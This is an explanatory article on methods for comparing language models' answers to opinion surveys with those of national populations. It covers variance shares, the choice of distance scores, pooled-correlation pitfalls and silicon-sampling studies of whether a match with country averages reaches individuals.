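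Gerhart cites a common rule of thumb that 1% of variance is a small effect, 9% a medium one and 25% a large one, so most of these estimates are too large to dismiss. Large surveys can also measure a country's average precisely even when the between-country share is low, but a precise average does not necessarily represent shared values. Wright and Van de Voorde distinguish averages that only summarise individual scores from averages meant to represent a consensus, for which researchers should first show that people in the group largely agree. Such agreement is hard to claim when the between-country share is 4%, or even 20%.

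### Values that people in most countries share

Fischer and Schwartz found broad agreement on values across countries, which in their view refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere attached high importance to values associated with autonomy, competence and relationships with others.

Only conformity values showed a pattern that would make them suitable for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings. This may help explain why the cultural map shows such large differences between countries, since its traditional to secular-rational axis includes questions about obedience and respect for authority. A researcher who asks a model about obedience and authority will probably find larger differences between countries than one who asks about the importance of friendship or independence.

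Countries can largely agree even when most of the variance in their answers lies between them. If everyone in one country answers 5.0 on a scale and everyone in another answers 5.2, all the variance lies between the countries, but the gap is only 0.2 points. A researcher therefore needs to look at the size of the gap as well as the between-country share of variance.

### Ten models and 50,116 respondents

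Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) of Ghent University applied the same distinction to language models in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They compared ten commercial models with each of the 50,116 respondents in the European Social Survey's 2023–24 round, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. The models were two GPT models from OpenAI, three Claude models from Anthropic, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and three from the French company Mistral, two of which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

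The researchers selected 47 questions about values and opinions, 21 from Schwartz's short questionnaire and the rest on subjects such as trust, climate change, European unification, gender equality and gay rights. The survey had tested three of the climate questions in three versions each, which made 53 items in all. The researchers put each question to each model 20 times in English, without naming a country, and used the model's most common answer. They excluded eight items for which at least one model never gave a valid answer.

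For each question, they calculated how close a respondent was to the model:

alignment score = 1 − (distance between the person's answer and the model's ÷ number of answer options)

A person's overall score is the average of their scores on all the questions. On a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 options, someone who answers 3 when the model answers 7 scores 1 − 4 ÷ 11, or 0.64. As written, the formula never gives a score of 0. A person who chooses the opposite end of a five-point scale from the model is four points away and still scores 0.2.

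A model can also raise its score by giving answers near the middle of the scale. On a five-point scale, an answer of 3 is at most two points from any respondent's, so it always scores at least 0.6. The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, but part of the difference could come from some models giving more middle answers. When the researchers resampled the models' repeated answers, the scores changed considerably, but the differences between groups of respondents stayed stable. The study is therefore more informative about which groups of respondents are closer to the models than about which model is closest to Europeans.

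Averaged over the ten models, the gaps between groups were as follows, with the group closer to the models named first:

| Groups compared | Gap in average alignment score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People who feel best and worst off on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

Alignment also rose with education, and jumped noticeably between people with a master's degree and those with a doctorate. Less religious people were closer to the models than more religious people. The researchers suggest that some of these patterns come from the questions on gender equality and gay rights, which most of the models either refused to answer or answered in favour of equal rights.

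Of the 30 countries, Swedes' answers were on average closest to the models' answers and Bulgarians' were farthest. The gap between the two countries was 0.09, or about 0.45 points on a five-point question, which was larger than the gap between groups on any of the 15 personal characteristics. The comparison somewhat favours finding a larger gap between countries, because the highest and lowest of 30 groups will usually be farther apart than two sexes or a handful of income categories.

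These comparisons also assume that the questions work the same way in every country. Wightman and colleagues cite earlier tests of Schwartz's questionnaire as support, but those tests did not justify comparing averages across all the countries. The researchers checked for extreme answering by calculating the scores of an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. Differences in extreme answering could not explain the main patterns, although they may have affected some groups.

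### Whether population composition explains the country gaps

Bulgaria has many Orthodox Christians and Sweden has many Protestants, so the difference in values between the two countries could partly be due to religion. To test for such composition effects, Wightman and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting. They trained a statistical model to estimate how likely a person was to live in each country, given their age, education, religion and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to respondents whose characteristics were unusual for their own country, so that each country's sample resembled the pooled sample from all 30 countries.

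Composition appears to explain little of the difference between countries, because reweighting barely moved the country averages closer together. The standard deviation of those averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across the ten models, the reduction ranged from about 1% to 15%, and for six of them it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

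Reweighting works only if each country has enough respondents of every kind. A survey of Sweden, for example, contains few Orthodox Christians, and giving them enormous weights would make the result unreliable. The researchers therefore capped the weights. Religious denomination remained noticeably unbalanced afterwards, and it was the characteristic with the widest gap in alignment, so some effect of religious composition may remain. The treatment of rare respondents also changed the result for a few countries. With capped weights, Israel moved from about 0.02 below the overall average to close to it, but it stayed near its original position when the researchers dropped the rare respondents instead. The broad order of the countries and the distances between them were similar with either method.

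### How much country says about a person's score

Wightman and colleagues also tried to predict each respondent's alignment score, and tested the predictions on people whose data they had held back. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variance in scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. The 15 personal characteristics together explained about as much as country alone, or less. Country and characteristics combined explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the variance.

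A method that allowed for interactions, such as education mattering more in one country than in another, predicted only moderately better than one that added the effects up. The differences between social groups therefore seem broadly similar across Europe. If graduates in Portugal are closer to a model's values than non-graduates are, the same is probably true in Poland.

When the researchers used only Schwartz's 21 value questions, country explained much less of the variance for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral's medium-sized model, and its share also fell relative to that of the personal characteristics. For Claude Opus 4.6, the clearest exception, country still explained much more than the characteristics did. Schwartz's questions are abstract, asking for instance whether a person finds it important that everyone is treated equally. Two people can agree on that and still disagree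 about whether gay couples should be allowed to adopt. The researchers suggest that questions about practical matters may capture a country's political climate and media as well as its people's values.

The figures of 7% to 28% describe alignment scores, which measure distance from a model, and cannot be read as the between-country share of values. Two invented cases show how far apart the two can be when a model answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 9:

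| Country A | Country B | Variance in answers explained by country | Variance in distance from the model explained by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 3 | Everyone answers 7 | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone answers 5 | Half answer 1, half answer 9 | 0% | 100% |

In the first case, the countries' opinions differ but are equally far from the model's. In the second, the countries have the same average, but only people in A agree with the model. The Ghent results show that the percentage depends on the model, since Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6 were compared with the same respondents' answers. A score averaged over dozens of questions also contains less random variation than a single answer, which is another reason not to compare these percentages with Hofstede's 4.2%.

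This study supports the use of country averages. Knowing which country a European lives in improves predictions of that person's closeness to a model, even after accounting for age, education, income, religion and eleven other characteristics. Those characteristics miss something about living in Sweden or Bulgaria, or about how people there answer surveys. A developer who compared graduates with non-graduates instead of comparing countries would lose information.

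Most of the variation in alignment scores is between people in the same country, even for Claude Opus 4.6, the model for which country mattered most. Country explained 27.8% of the variation in its scores, which, combined with the spread of its country averages, implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 within a typical country. The scores of two randomly chosen people from the same country would then differ by about 0.06 on average, compared with about 0.04 for the averages of two randomly chosen countries. For Mistral Large, the same calculation gives about 0.07 for two people and 0.02 for two countries.

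## How the choice of distance score changes which country comes closest

Two researchers with the same model answers and survey data can name different countries as closest to the model if they use different distance formulas. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave questionnaires to language models. For 16 of them, it gives the score used to compare the model with people, and those 16 studies used eight different kinds of score.

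### Two countries and five scores

Suppose a model always answers 3 on a five-point scale. In country X, half the people answer 1 and half answer 5. In country Y, 80% answer 4 and 20% answer 3. Which country is closer depends on the score:

| Score | Country X | Country Y | Closer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0 | 0.8 | X |
| Distance to individuals | 2 | 0.8 | Y |
| Wasserstein distance | 2 | 0.8 | Y |
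| Jensen–Shannon distance | 1 | 0.78 | Y |
| Correlation across questions | undefined | undefined | neither |

The difference of averages is the simplest:

difference of averages = |model's average answer − country average|

The average answer is 3 in X, the same as the model's answer, and 3.8 in Y. X is therefore a perfect match on any score that compares averages, even though nobody there gives the model's answer. Tao and colleagues' distance on the cultural map is a score of this kind, and so is the mean squared difference, which squares the gap on each question before averaging over the questions.

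The distance to individuals reverses the order of the two steps, measuring each person's distance first and averaging afterwards:

distance to individuals = average over all people of |model's answer − person's answer|

Everyone in country X is two points from the model. In country Y, 80% of people are one point away and the rest agree with it. Wightman and colleagues' alignment score uses this distance.

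The Wasserstein distance compares two answer distributions. It is the least movement that would turn one into the other, where moving 10% of the answers by two points counts as 0.2:

Wasserstein distance = sum over the options of |share of the model's answers at or below the option − share of people's answers at or below it|

Santurkar and colleagues used it for OpinionQA. Liu and colleagues adopted their version, which divides the distance by one less than the number of options and subtracts the result from 1. The model in the example would score 0.5 with X and 0.8 with Y.

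The Wasserstein distance equals the distance to individuals when a model always gives the same answer, but the two differ once its answers vary. Suppose a second model answers 1 half the time and 5 half the time. Its Wasserstein distance is 0 from X, which has the same distribution, and 1.8 from Y. But the expected gap between one of its answers and a randomly chosen person's answer is 2 points in both countries. The Wasserstein distance suits a researcher who treats the model as a population, while the distance to individuals suits one who treats each answer as something a user will read.

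The Jensen–Shannon distance also compares distributions, but without regard to the order of the options. Let M be the average of the model's distribution and the country's:

KL(P, M) = sum over the options of P × log₂(P ÷ M)

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ × KL(model, M) + ½ × KL(country, M)

Jensen–Shannon distance = √(Jensen–Shannon divergence)

The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common, as with the model and X. For Y the distance is 0.78, the square root of the divergence, 0.61. If the 80% in Y who answer 4 all switched to 5, the Jensen–Shannon distance would stay at 0.78, while the Wasserstein distance would double to 1.6. Because the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, it is a poor choice for rating scales but a reasonable one for questions whose options have no order, such as which country is the greatest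 threat.

Correlation can only be computed across several questions, and it is undefined for a model that answers 3 to all of them, because its answers do not vary. When a model's answers do vary, the closest country by correlation can differ from the closest by average distance. For example, a model that answers 3, 4 and 5 to three questions has a correlation of 1 with a country whose averages are 1, 2 and 3, although that country is 2 points away on every question. The model's correlation is 0 with a country whose averages are 4, 4.5 and 4, which is only 0.83 points away on average.

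Distance scores also disagree on real data. Libovický compared four small open models with survey respondents using the mean squared difference and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the formulas above. The two scores correlated at 0.47 overall, but at 0.83 for the French model Mistral and only 0.28 for Meta's LLaMA 3. Sampling many answers from LLaMA 3, instead of taking the single most likely one, moved it closer to Americans by mean squared difference (from 0.098 to 0.073) but farther from them by KL divergence (from 1.71 to 2.99).

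### Why agreement within a country matters

With squared distances, a short calculation shows exactly how scores based on individuals differ from scores based on averages. Let a be the model's answer, x a person's answer and m the country average. Then:

x − a = (x − m) + (m − a)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (x − m)², (m − a)² and the product 2 × (x − m) × (m − a). When a researcher averages over everyone in the country, the product disappears, because deviations above and below the average cancel out. The average of (x − m)² is the within-country variance, so:

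mean squared distance to individuals = squared distance to the country average + within-country variance

For X this is 0 + 4 = 4, and for Y it is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8.

A country's variance is the same whatever the model answers. If several models each give one fixed answer, their order of closeness to a single country therefore does not depend on whether the researcher measures distance to individual people or to the country's average. The order of countries for a single model can change, because variance differs between countries. Suppose the within-country variance on divorce is 8 in one country and 6 in another. A model that exactly matches the first country's average is still closer to people in the second if the two countries' averages are less than 1.4 points (√2) apart.

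Scores based on individuals favor countries whose people agree with one another. This is correct for measuring how often users will disagree with the model, because more people will in a divided country, but it is misleading for judging whether the model leans towards the country's norms. Subtracting the variance removes this advantage but leaves only the squared difference of averages, which makes X a perfect match. Reporting both the variance and the squared difference avoids the choice and requires only one extra column.

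Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) make a similar case about whole sets of values in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*. They argue that an average value profile represents a country only if its people's profiles resemble each other. In Schwartz's theory, people who care most about stimulation tend to care least about tradition, conformity and security. If half a country has this profile and half has the opposite one, the average shows moderate concern for all four values, which may describe nobody.

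Witte and colleagues instead sorted European Social Survey respondents into ten types by which of ten ideal rankings of values their own ranking resembled, and put people who fitted none in an eleventh class. They then compared countries by how common each type was. A researcher could classify a model the same way and report what share of each country's people belong to the model's type.

### GlobalOpinionQA and its score

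The GlobalOpinionQA data set made it common to compare whole distributions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built it at the AI company Anthropic and described it in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's global surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Most of the questions are about politics and policy or about particular countries and regions.

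The researchers tested one Anthropic model, trained mostly on English text and on feedback from North Americans. They ended each prompt just before the letter of the chosen option and recorded the model's probability for each letter. Each country's similarity score was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between its answer distribution and the model's, averaged over the questions for which the country had data.

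By default, the model was most similar to the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Shuffling the answer options did not change the main conclusions. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model most similar to speakers of those languages.

A country prompt, which asked how someone from a particular country would answer, usually moved the model's answers towards that country's, but it could overshoot on individual questions. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model put 0.8% on "morally unacceptable" by default and 73.9% when answering for a Russian. About 31% of actual Russians chose that option, and 42.1% chose "morally acceptable", to which the model gave 0.5%.

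Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that opinions vary a great deal within a country and that it is unclear how to handle this disagreement. Their score is less affected by this problem than a difference of averages, because it compares the probability the model gives each option with the share of people who chose it, so a divided country and a united one look different on a single question. The shape of the model's own distribution is a bigger problem.

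### Answers that hardly vary and answers that vary too evenly

One question asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model put 1.35% on the economy, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it.

When a model puts all its probability on one option, the Jensen–Shannon distance depends only on the share of people who chose that option, not on how everyone else divided among the others. On the democracy question, the score therefore ranks the three countries by how many people prefer democracy. Averaged over thousands of questions, it ranks countries by how often their people pick the model's top option. This rate of agreement with a single respondent, the model, is meaningful, but "similarity of opinion distributions" is a misleading name for it.

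Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), chose an older model, GPT-3.5 Instruct, because newer models such as GPT-4 tended to give extreme probabilities and refused more often. They used the Wasserstein distance to compare it with 64 countries and territories on 47 questions. The older model's distributions are easier to compare, but the study does not measure the newer models.

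Models can also err in the opposite direction, by spreading probability too evenly across the options. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from an American census survey to 39 models and averaged the results over different orders of the options. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, gave nearly the same probability to every option. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but every model's answers were closer on average to a uniform distribution than to the population of the United States or of any single state. GPT-4 came closest to the census answers, but it was closer to them than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

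A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will seem to resemble divided populations. If the model in the earlier example did this over the five options, its average would still be 3, but its Wasserstein distance would be 0.8 from X and 1.2 from Y, so the closest country would change from Y to X.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models were closer to groups whose answers were spread more evenly over the options. This held in the census data, in OpinionQA and in the surveys behind GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models poorly represent widowed people and people aged 65 and over. These are the marital status and the age group whose answers are farthest from uniform, so their distance from the models may reflect how much their members agree with each other rather than what they think.

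Census questions about a person's sex or health insurance are strange to ask a language model, and the 39 models are old. The replication with opinion surveys matters more because it shows that a ranking can result solely from how a group's answers are distributed. Current models more often show the opposite pattern of repeating one answer, which under the Wasserstein distance favours countries whose people agree with each other.

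### Answers in the middle of the scale

Liu and colleagues' formula, like the score Wightman and colleagues used, favours models that answer near the middle of the scale. On a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 cannot score below 0.5 with any country.

Libovický describes a study by Sukiennik and colleagues (2025) that gave Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models and compared them with 20 countries. The models generally fell in the cultural middle ground, and the United States was the best match. If a model avoids taking sides, a score based on the difference between averages will place it near countries with moderate averages. Those include countries where people are moderate and countries like X, where opposite camps cancel out in the average.

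As a simple check, Wightman and colleagues scored an imaginary respondent who always picks the midpoint. If the countries fall in nearly the same order of distance from that respondent as from the model, the ranking is little evidence of the model's opinions.

### Questions on different scales

To stop questions with long scales from outweighing the others, Libovický rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, and Qi and colleagues divided each distance by the number of options minus one.

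Dividing each difference by the range of the scale gives every question the same maximum distance, but not the same typical distance. Qi and colleagues' 47 questions mix yes-or-no questions with rating scales. If 80% of a model's answers are yes and 50% of a country's are, the distance is 0.3. On a ten-point scale, the two averages would have to differ by about 2.7 points to give the same distance. Yes-or-no questions can therefore have a disproportionate effect on the ranking.

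Pooling questions in a correlation causes a different problem, even when they all use the same scale. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models to recall a country's social norms and rate how acceptable its people find each of 19 behaviours. It then calculated one correlation for each model across 1,045 country-behaviour pairs. The highest was 0.90, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

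Such a correlation mixes differences between countries with differences between topics. People almost everywhere consider bribery worse than divorce, and a model can earn a high correlation by knowing only that:

| | Survey average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce, country A | 7 | 6 |
| Divorce, country B | 5 | 6 |
| Bribery, country A | 1.5 | 2 |
| Bribery, country B | 2 | 2 |

The correlation over the four pairs is 0.95, even though the model gives the same answers for both countries. Claude 3 Opus may well distinguish between countries better than this, but the pooled correlation cannot show how much better. A separate correlation across countries for each topic would show that.

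Pooling also makes the regional gap in *EvalMORAAL* harder to interpret. The correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for others. If people in a region consider nearly all 19 behaviours unjustifiable, the region's averages for those behaviours lie close together, and errors of a given size lower the correlation more than they would if the averages were spread out. This could produce part of the gap even if the models were equally accurate everywhere.

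### Missing answers that count as opinions

Two later studies with overlapping authors followed Papadopoulou and colleagues in replacing missing answers with zero, with opposite effects. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, inserted the zeros into the original scale from 1 to 10, averaged each country's answers and then rescaled the averages to run from −1 to 1. *EvalMORAAL* rescaled the answers before inserting the zeros, so each zero counted as the midpoint, equivalent to 5.5 on the original scale.

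Suppose that a fifth of a country's respondents do not answer:

| Average of those who answer | Missing answers left out | Missing answers set to 0 before rescaling | Missing answers set to 0 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 |

The table gives all averages on the original scale. Inserting zeros before rescaling makes every country look stricter, while inserting them afterwards pulls every country towards the middle of the scale, and so towards any model that gives middling answers. Both distortions are largest where the most people decline to answer, which is probably where the question is most sensitive.

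*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* also put zeros in place of the code for questions that a country's survey had not asked. A country that skipped a question would then have an average of 0 on it, which is stricter than "never justifiable". Leaving out missing answers is safer, although it assumes that people who don't answer think like those who do.

### When the closest country is still far away

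Some country always comes closest, even when the model fits all of them badly. Distances between human populations help to judge the fit. On answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Libovický found a mean squared difference of 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. LLaMA 3's smallest difference from the United States was 0.059, more than six times Britain's. With one method, EuroLLM, a model for European languages, differed from the United States by 0.165, much more than Germany differs from Iran. Mistral's difference was 0.022 with the most favourable method, within the range for two Western countries. These were small models, but the same baseline would work for any model.

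The sociologist Julien Boelaert and colleagues (2025) doubt that language models resemble any human group. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, they contrast two familiar views, that models can stand in for the public and that models take the side of particular social groups or countries. In their experiment with survey questionnaires, the models' answers were strongly biased and varied very little. On each question, the answers matched only a small region of the range of social positions, and that region changed at random from question to question. The bias, which the researchers call machine bias, was hard to relate to any social group. They attribute most of the error to how language models work and not only to the text they learned from.

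If this is right, a model might answer like a Swedish pensioner about taxes and like a young Mexican about religion. Its average distance over a hundred questions would then be similar and fairly large for every country, and which country came closest would be largely due to chance. The narrow range of Liu and colleagues' scores is compatible with this, though the range would also be narrow if the countries shared many opinions.

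Rankings still show some consistent patterns, however. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Instruct was closer to richer countries and to Western ones, and that national income was the strongest of five predictors. Tao and colleagues and Atari and colleagues found similar patterns with other questions and scores. A model could have a small but consistent lean towards rich countries as well as a larger error that changes from question to question. A researcher can test for this by splitting the questions into two random halves and ranking the countries on each. If the same countries lead both times, the lean is real, even if the model isn't close to any of them.

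### Scores for consensus and for equality

Several scores from 2026 measure something other than how close a model's answers are to a population's. Libovický's self-correlation distance compares which opinions go together. It takes the correlation between every pair of questions, once across survey respondents and once across repeated runs of a model, and measures how much the two sets differ. This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations and from about 1.1 to 2.1 for the models. Mistral came closest to the American averages but was at 1.62 in this test, so a researcher who used only averages would have judged it much more American than its pattern of opinions was.

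*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) borrows cultural consensus theory from anthropology. The method correlates the answers of each pair of respondents, then finds the single pattern that accounts for most of the agreement. The share of variation that this pattern explains measures how strong the consensus is. The consensus answer is an average that gives more weight to respondents who follow the pattern closely.

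They calculated this for people in ten countries and for 60 sets of model answers per country, from ten models with six country prompts each. Two figures then compare the models with the people:

consensus consistency = share of questions on which the two rounded consensus answers are the same

difference in consensus strength = share explained among models − share explained among people

The results differed widely by topic, as these averages for five ethnically diverse and five less diverse countries show:

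| Topic | Consistency, diverse countries | Consistency, less diverse countries | Difference in strength, diverse countries | Difference in strength, less diverse countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | 0.228 | 0.121 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | 0.202 | 0.150 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.031 | −0.305 |

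On religion, a score based on averages would show a good match. The consensus method also shows that the models agreed with each other more than people in those countries do. On science and technology, the models again agreed with each other more than people do, but mostly on answers that differed from people's.

Five of the ten models belong to the Chinese Qwen family, so some of the agreement may come from their common origin. The method can also make a divided country look united. If a country consisted of two equal camps with exactly opposite answers, a single pattern would explain all the variation, with positive weights for one camp and negative weights for the other. Pothugunta and Lalor use the absolute values of the weights, so the two camps would look like one group in perfect agreement.

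Jian and colleagues ask whether a model represents all countries equally well. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which they average over groups within each country. Their inequality index is the standard deviation of the countries' accuracies divided by the mean, so 0 means perfect equality. They also combine accuracy and equality in one figure, where lower is better:

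combined score = √(average Jensen–Shannon divergence × inequality index)

Suppose one model has accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 in two countries, and another has 0.72 and 0.68. The first is more accurate on average (0.75 against 0.70), but its inequality index is 0.20, against 0.03 for the second. Their combined scores are 0.22 and 0.09, and lower is better, so the second model ranks higher. The formula even gives a perfect 0 to any model that is equally bad everywhere, which is a good reason to report accuracy separately, as the researchers do.

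The choice of score affects which remedies look successful. Further training in a particular language improved accuracy for speakers of that language, but unevenly, and training on human preferences did not systematically improve accuracy or equality. Adding information to the prompt improved both more often. A developer who looked only at the average, or only at the target country, could count a change as progress even if it widened the gap between countries.

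The index also inherits the weaknesses of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A model that spreads its answers evenly will be more accurate for divided countries than for united ones, and one that repeats a single answer will be more accurate wherever that answer is popular. Some of the measured inequality may therefore come from differences in how much people within each country agree, even if the model has equally good information about every country.

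## Whether a match with country averages reaches individuals

A model can match a country's average answer without predicting what any person there thinks. Suppose three Finns answer 2, 5 and 8 to the question about divorce, and a model answering for them gives 8, 5 and 2. Both averages are 5, but the model has swapped the answers of the strictest and most tolerant people. A researcher could shuffle a model's answers at random among the people of each country without changing any country's average or distribution of answers, so comparing averages or distributions cannot show whether the model gives the right answers for the right people.

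Researchers can use silicon sampling to test whether a match with country averages extends to individuals. They describe a real survey respondent to a model, ask it to answer as that person, and compare its answers with the respondent's own. The method measures what a model can predict from a description, not what it answers by default.

### Two correlations from the same answers

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used one set of simulated answers to measure the match with both country averages and individuals. Wang drew 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey's 2023–24 round, as many as the smallest national sample allowed, and described each in English with 20 characteristics, such as age, education, income and left–right position. Two open models then answered 42 questions as each person,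 on subjects from trust in the police to adoption by same-sex couples. The models were Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion.

Wang calculated two correlations:

between-country correlation = for one question, the correlation across the 30 countries between the model's average answer and the respondents' average answer

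within-country correlation = for one question in one country, the correlation across respondents between the model's answer for a person and that person's own answer

For the three Finns, the within-country correlation is −1, although the averages match perfectly.

Wang then varied what the prompt revealed about each respondent. These are the median between-country correlations over the 42 questions for Qwen, the better of the two models:

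| Information in the prompt | Median between-country correlation |
|---|---|
| Age and sex | −0.03 |
| Country | 0.52 |
| Age, sex and country | 0.52 |
| Full profile, including country | 0.44 |
| Full profile without country or region | 0.34 |

The country's name produced nearly all of the match, and age and sex added nothing. Adding political or socioeconomic details to a prompt that already named the country made the ranking of countries slightly worse. Without the name, the full profile still reached 0.34, probably because the other details are associated with the country. A simple text classifier could identify the country from these profiles 29% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing.

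Within countries, the models predicted almost nothing about individuals' answers. Whether the prompt told the model to be the person or to predict the person's answer, the median within-country correlation was at most 0.028 for either model, which corresponds to less than 0.1% of the variation in people's answers. A linear regression on age, sex, education, income and left–right position reached 0.21, or about 4% of the variation. The regression had the advantage of learning from the respondents' real answers, but its result shows that the profiles contained information that the models did not use. When Wang reran the same prompts, 95% of the within-country variation in Qwen's answers was random.

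Wang also checked whether the model predicted individuals best in the countries whose averages it matched best. For each country, Wang correlated the model's 42 average answers with the respondents' 42 average answers, ranked the countries by the result, and compared this with a ranking by within-country correlation. The two rankings disagreed on 232 of the 435 possible pairs of countries, slightly more than the half expected if they were unrelated. Switzerland had a correlation of 0.91 for averages and 0.014 within the country. Israel had 0.75 for averages and 0.077 within the country, the highest within-country figure of all. The within-country ranking therefore rests on tiny differences, but nothing in it suggests that the model predicts individuals better in countries whose averages it matches well.

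Even for country averages, a method without a language model did better. Wang estimated each country's average from the averages of other countries in its region. These estimates missed the true average by a median of 5.6% of the scale's length, compared with 18% for Qwen, and were more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. They also ranked the countries somewhat better, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.44 for Qwen, although Qwen did about as well (0.52) when given only the country's name. The method requires survey data from neighbouring countries, which anyone who validates a model across Europe already has.

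### Why the same data gave a correlation of 0.82

When Wang pooled all 1,260 averages (30 countries times 42 questions), the correlation was 0.82, almost twice the median correlation for individual questions. As with the pooled correlation in *EvalMORAAL*, the figure is high mainly because it reflects differences between questions as well as between countries. Here the questions also use different scales, some from 0 to 10 and others from 1 to 4, which pushes their averages further apart.

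Robinson's equation, which divides a correlation among individuals into a part between groups and a part within them, also describes this case, with questions as the groups. Suppose that nine-tenths of the variation in the 1,260 averages lies between questions, for the model and the respondents alike. If the correlation between question averages is 0.87 and the correlation across countries within a question is 0.4, then:

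pooled correlation = 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.82

A model that could not distinguish between countries would still score 0.78 on the pooled correlation. Treating that correlation as evidence about countries is therefore an aggregation error, related to the ecological fallacy. The scores for single countries, such as Switzerland's 0.91, have the same weakness because each is calculated across 42 questions with different scales. This helps explain why even Bulgaria, the worst-matched country, scored 0.69.

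### Countries in reverse order

Qwen's between-country correlation was negative on 11 of the 42 questions, so it tended to rank the countries backwards on those questions. The lowest correlation was −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The correlation on trust in the police was +0.82.

Ten of the 11 questions had reversed numbering. On the question about gay men and lesbians, for example, 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement. Survey respondents see a card that explains the numbers, but Wang's prompt gave only a range, such as "1-5". A model that associates Sweden with tolerance might choose a high number for Swedes because it treats high numbers as agreement.

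Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions, with four versions of each prompt. The prompt either named the country or did not, and the scale either used bare numbers or described its two endpoints in words. With bare numbers, naming the country improved the ranking on normally numbered questions and worsened it on reversed ones. With labelled endpoints, naming the country helped on every normally numbered question and on eight of the ten reversed questions in the main analysis. Qwen's median correlation on the 22 questions was about 0.32 with bare numbers and 0.65 with labels.

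Llama showed the same pattern, so the backwards rankings seem to come mostly from a misread scale rather than from false ideas about the countries. Labelling the scale may not fully fix the problem, because some of the gap between normal and reversed questions remained when Wang left out the two questions that had changed most. The comparison with neighbouring countries is also less decisive, because Wang ran it with bare numbers, and a model given labelled scales might rank countries better than their neighbours' averages do.

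Labels improved the match with individuals much less. With them, the median within-country correlation on the 22 questions rose from 0.010 to 0.079, still far below the regression's 0.21.

### Tests on larger models

Wang's models are small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones predict individuals better. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, simulated more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 65 from a 2024 survey in all 27 countries of the European Union. They gave four commercial models a detailed profile of each person and asked about attitudes to artificial intelligence. These are the correlations for an index of eight questions about its use at work, such as monitoring staff or dismissing them automatically:

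| Model | Across country averages | Across individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.19 | 0.37 |

GPT-4.1 mini had the highest correlation across individuals but the lowest, by a small margin, across countries, so a ranking based only on correlation with country averages would have placed it last. The ranking for individuals also depends on the measure, since Claude's answers had the smallest average error although their correlation was slightly lower than GPT-4.1 mini's.

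The correlations across individuals pool people from all 27 countries, so they partly reflect differences between countries, though this contribution is probably small. If a tenth of the variation lies between countries, Robinson's equation implies that Claude's correlation within countries was about 0.33, roughly four times the 0.079 that Qwen reached with labelled scales. Model size may not be the only reason for the gap. The profiles covered trust in institutions and experience of AI at work, which are closer to the subject of the questions than age or income is. Averaging eight answers also removes some of the randomness in individual answers. Given the same information, conventional statistical models that learned from other respondents' answers reached correlations of up to 0.54.

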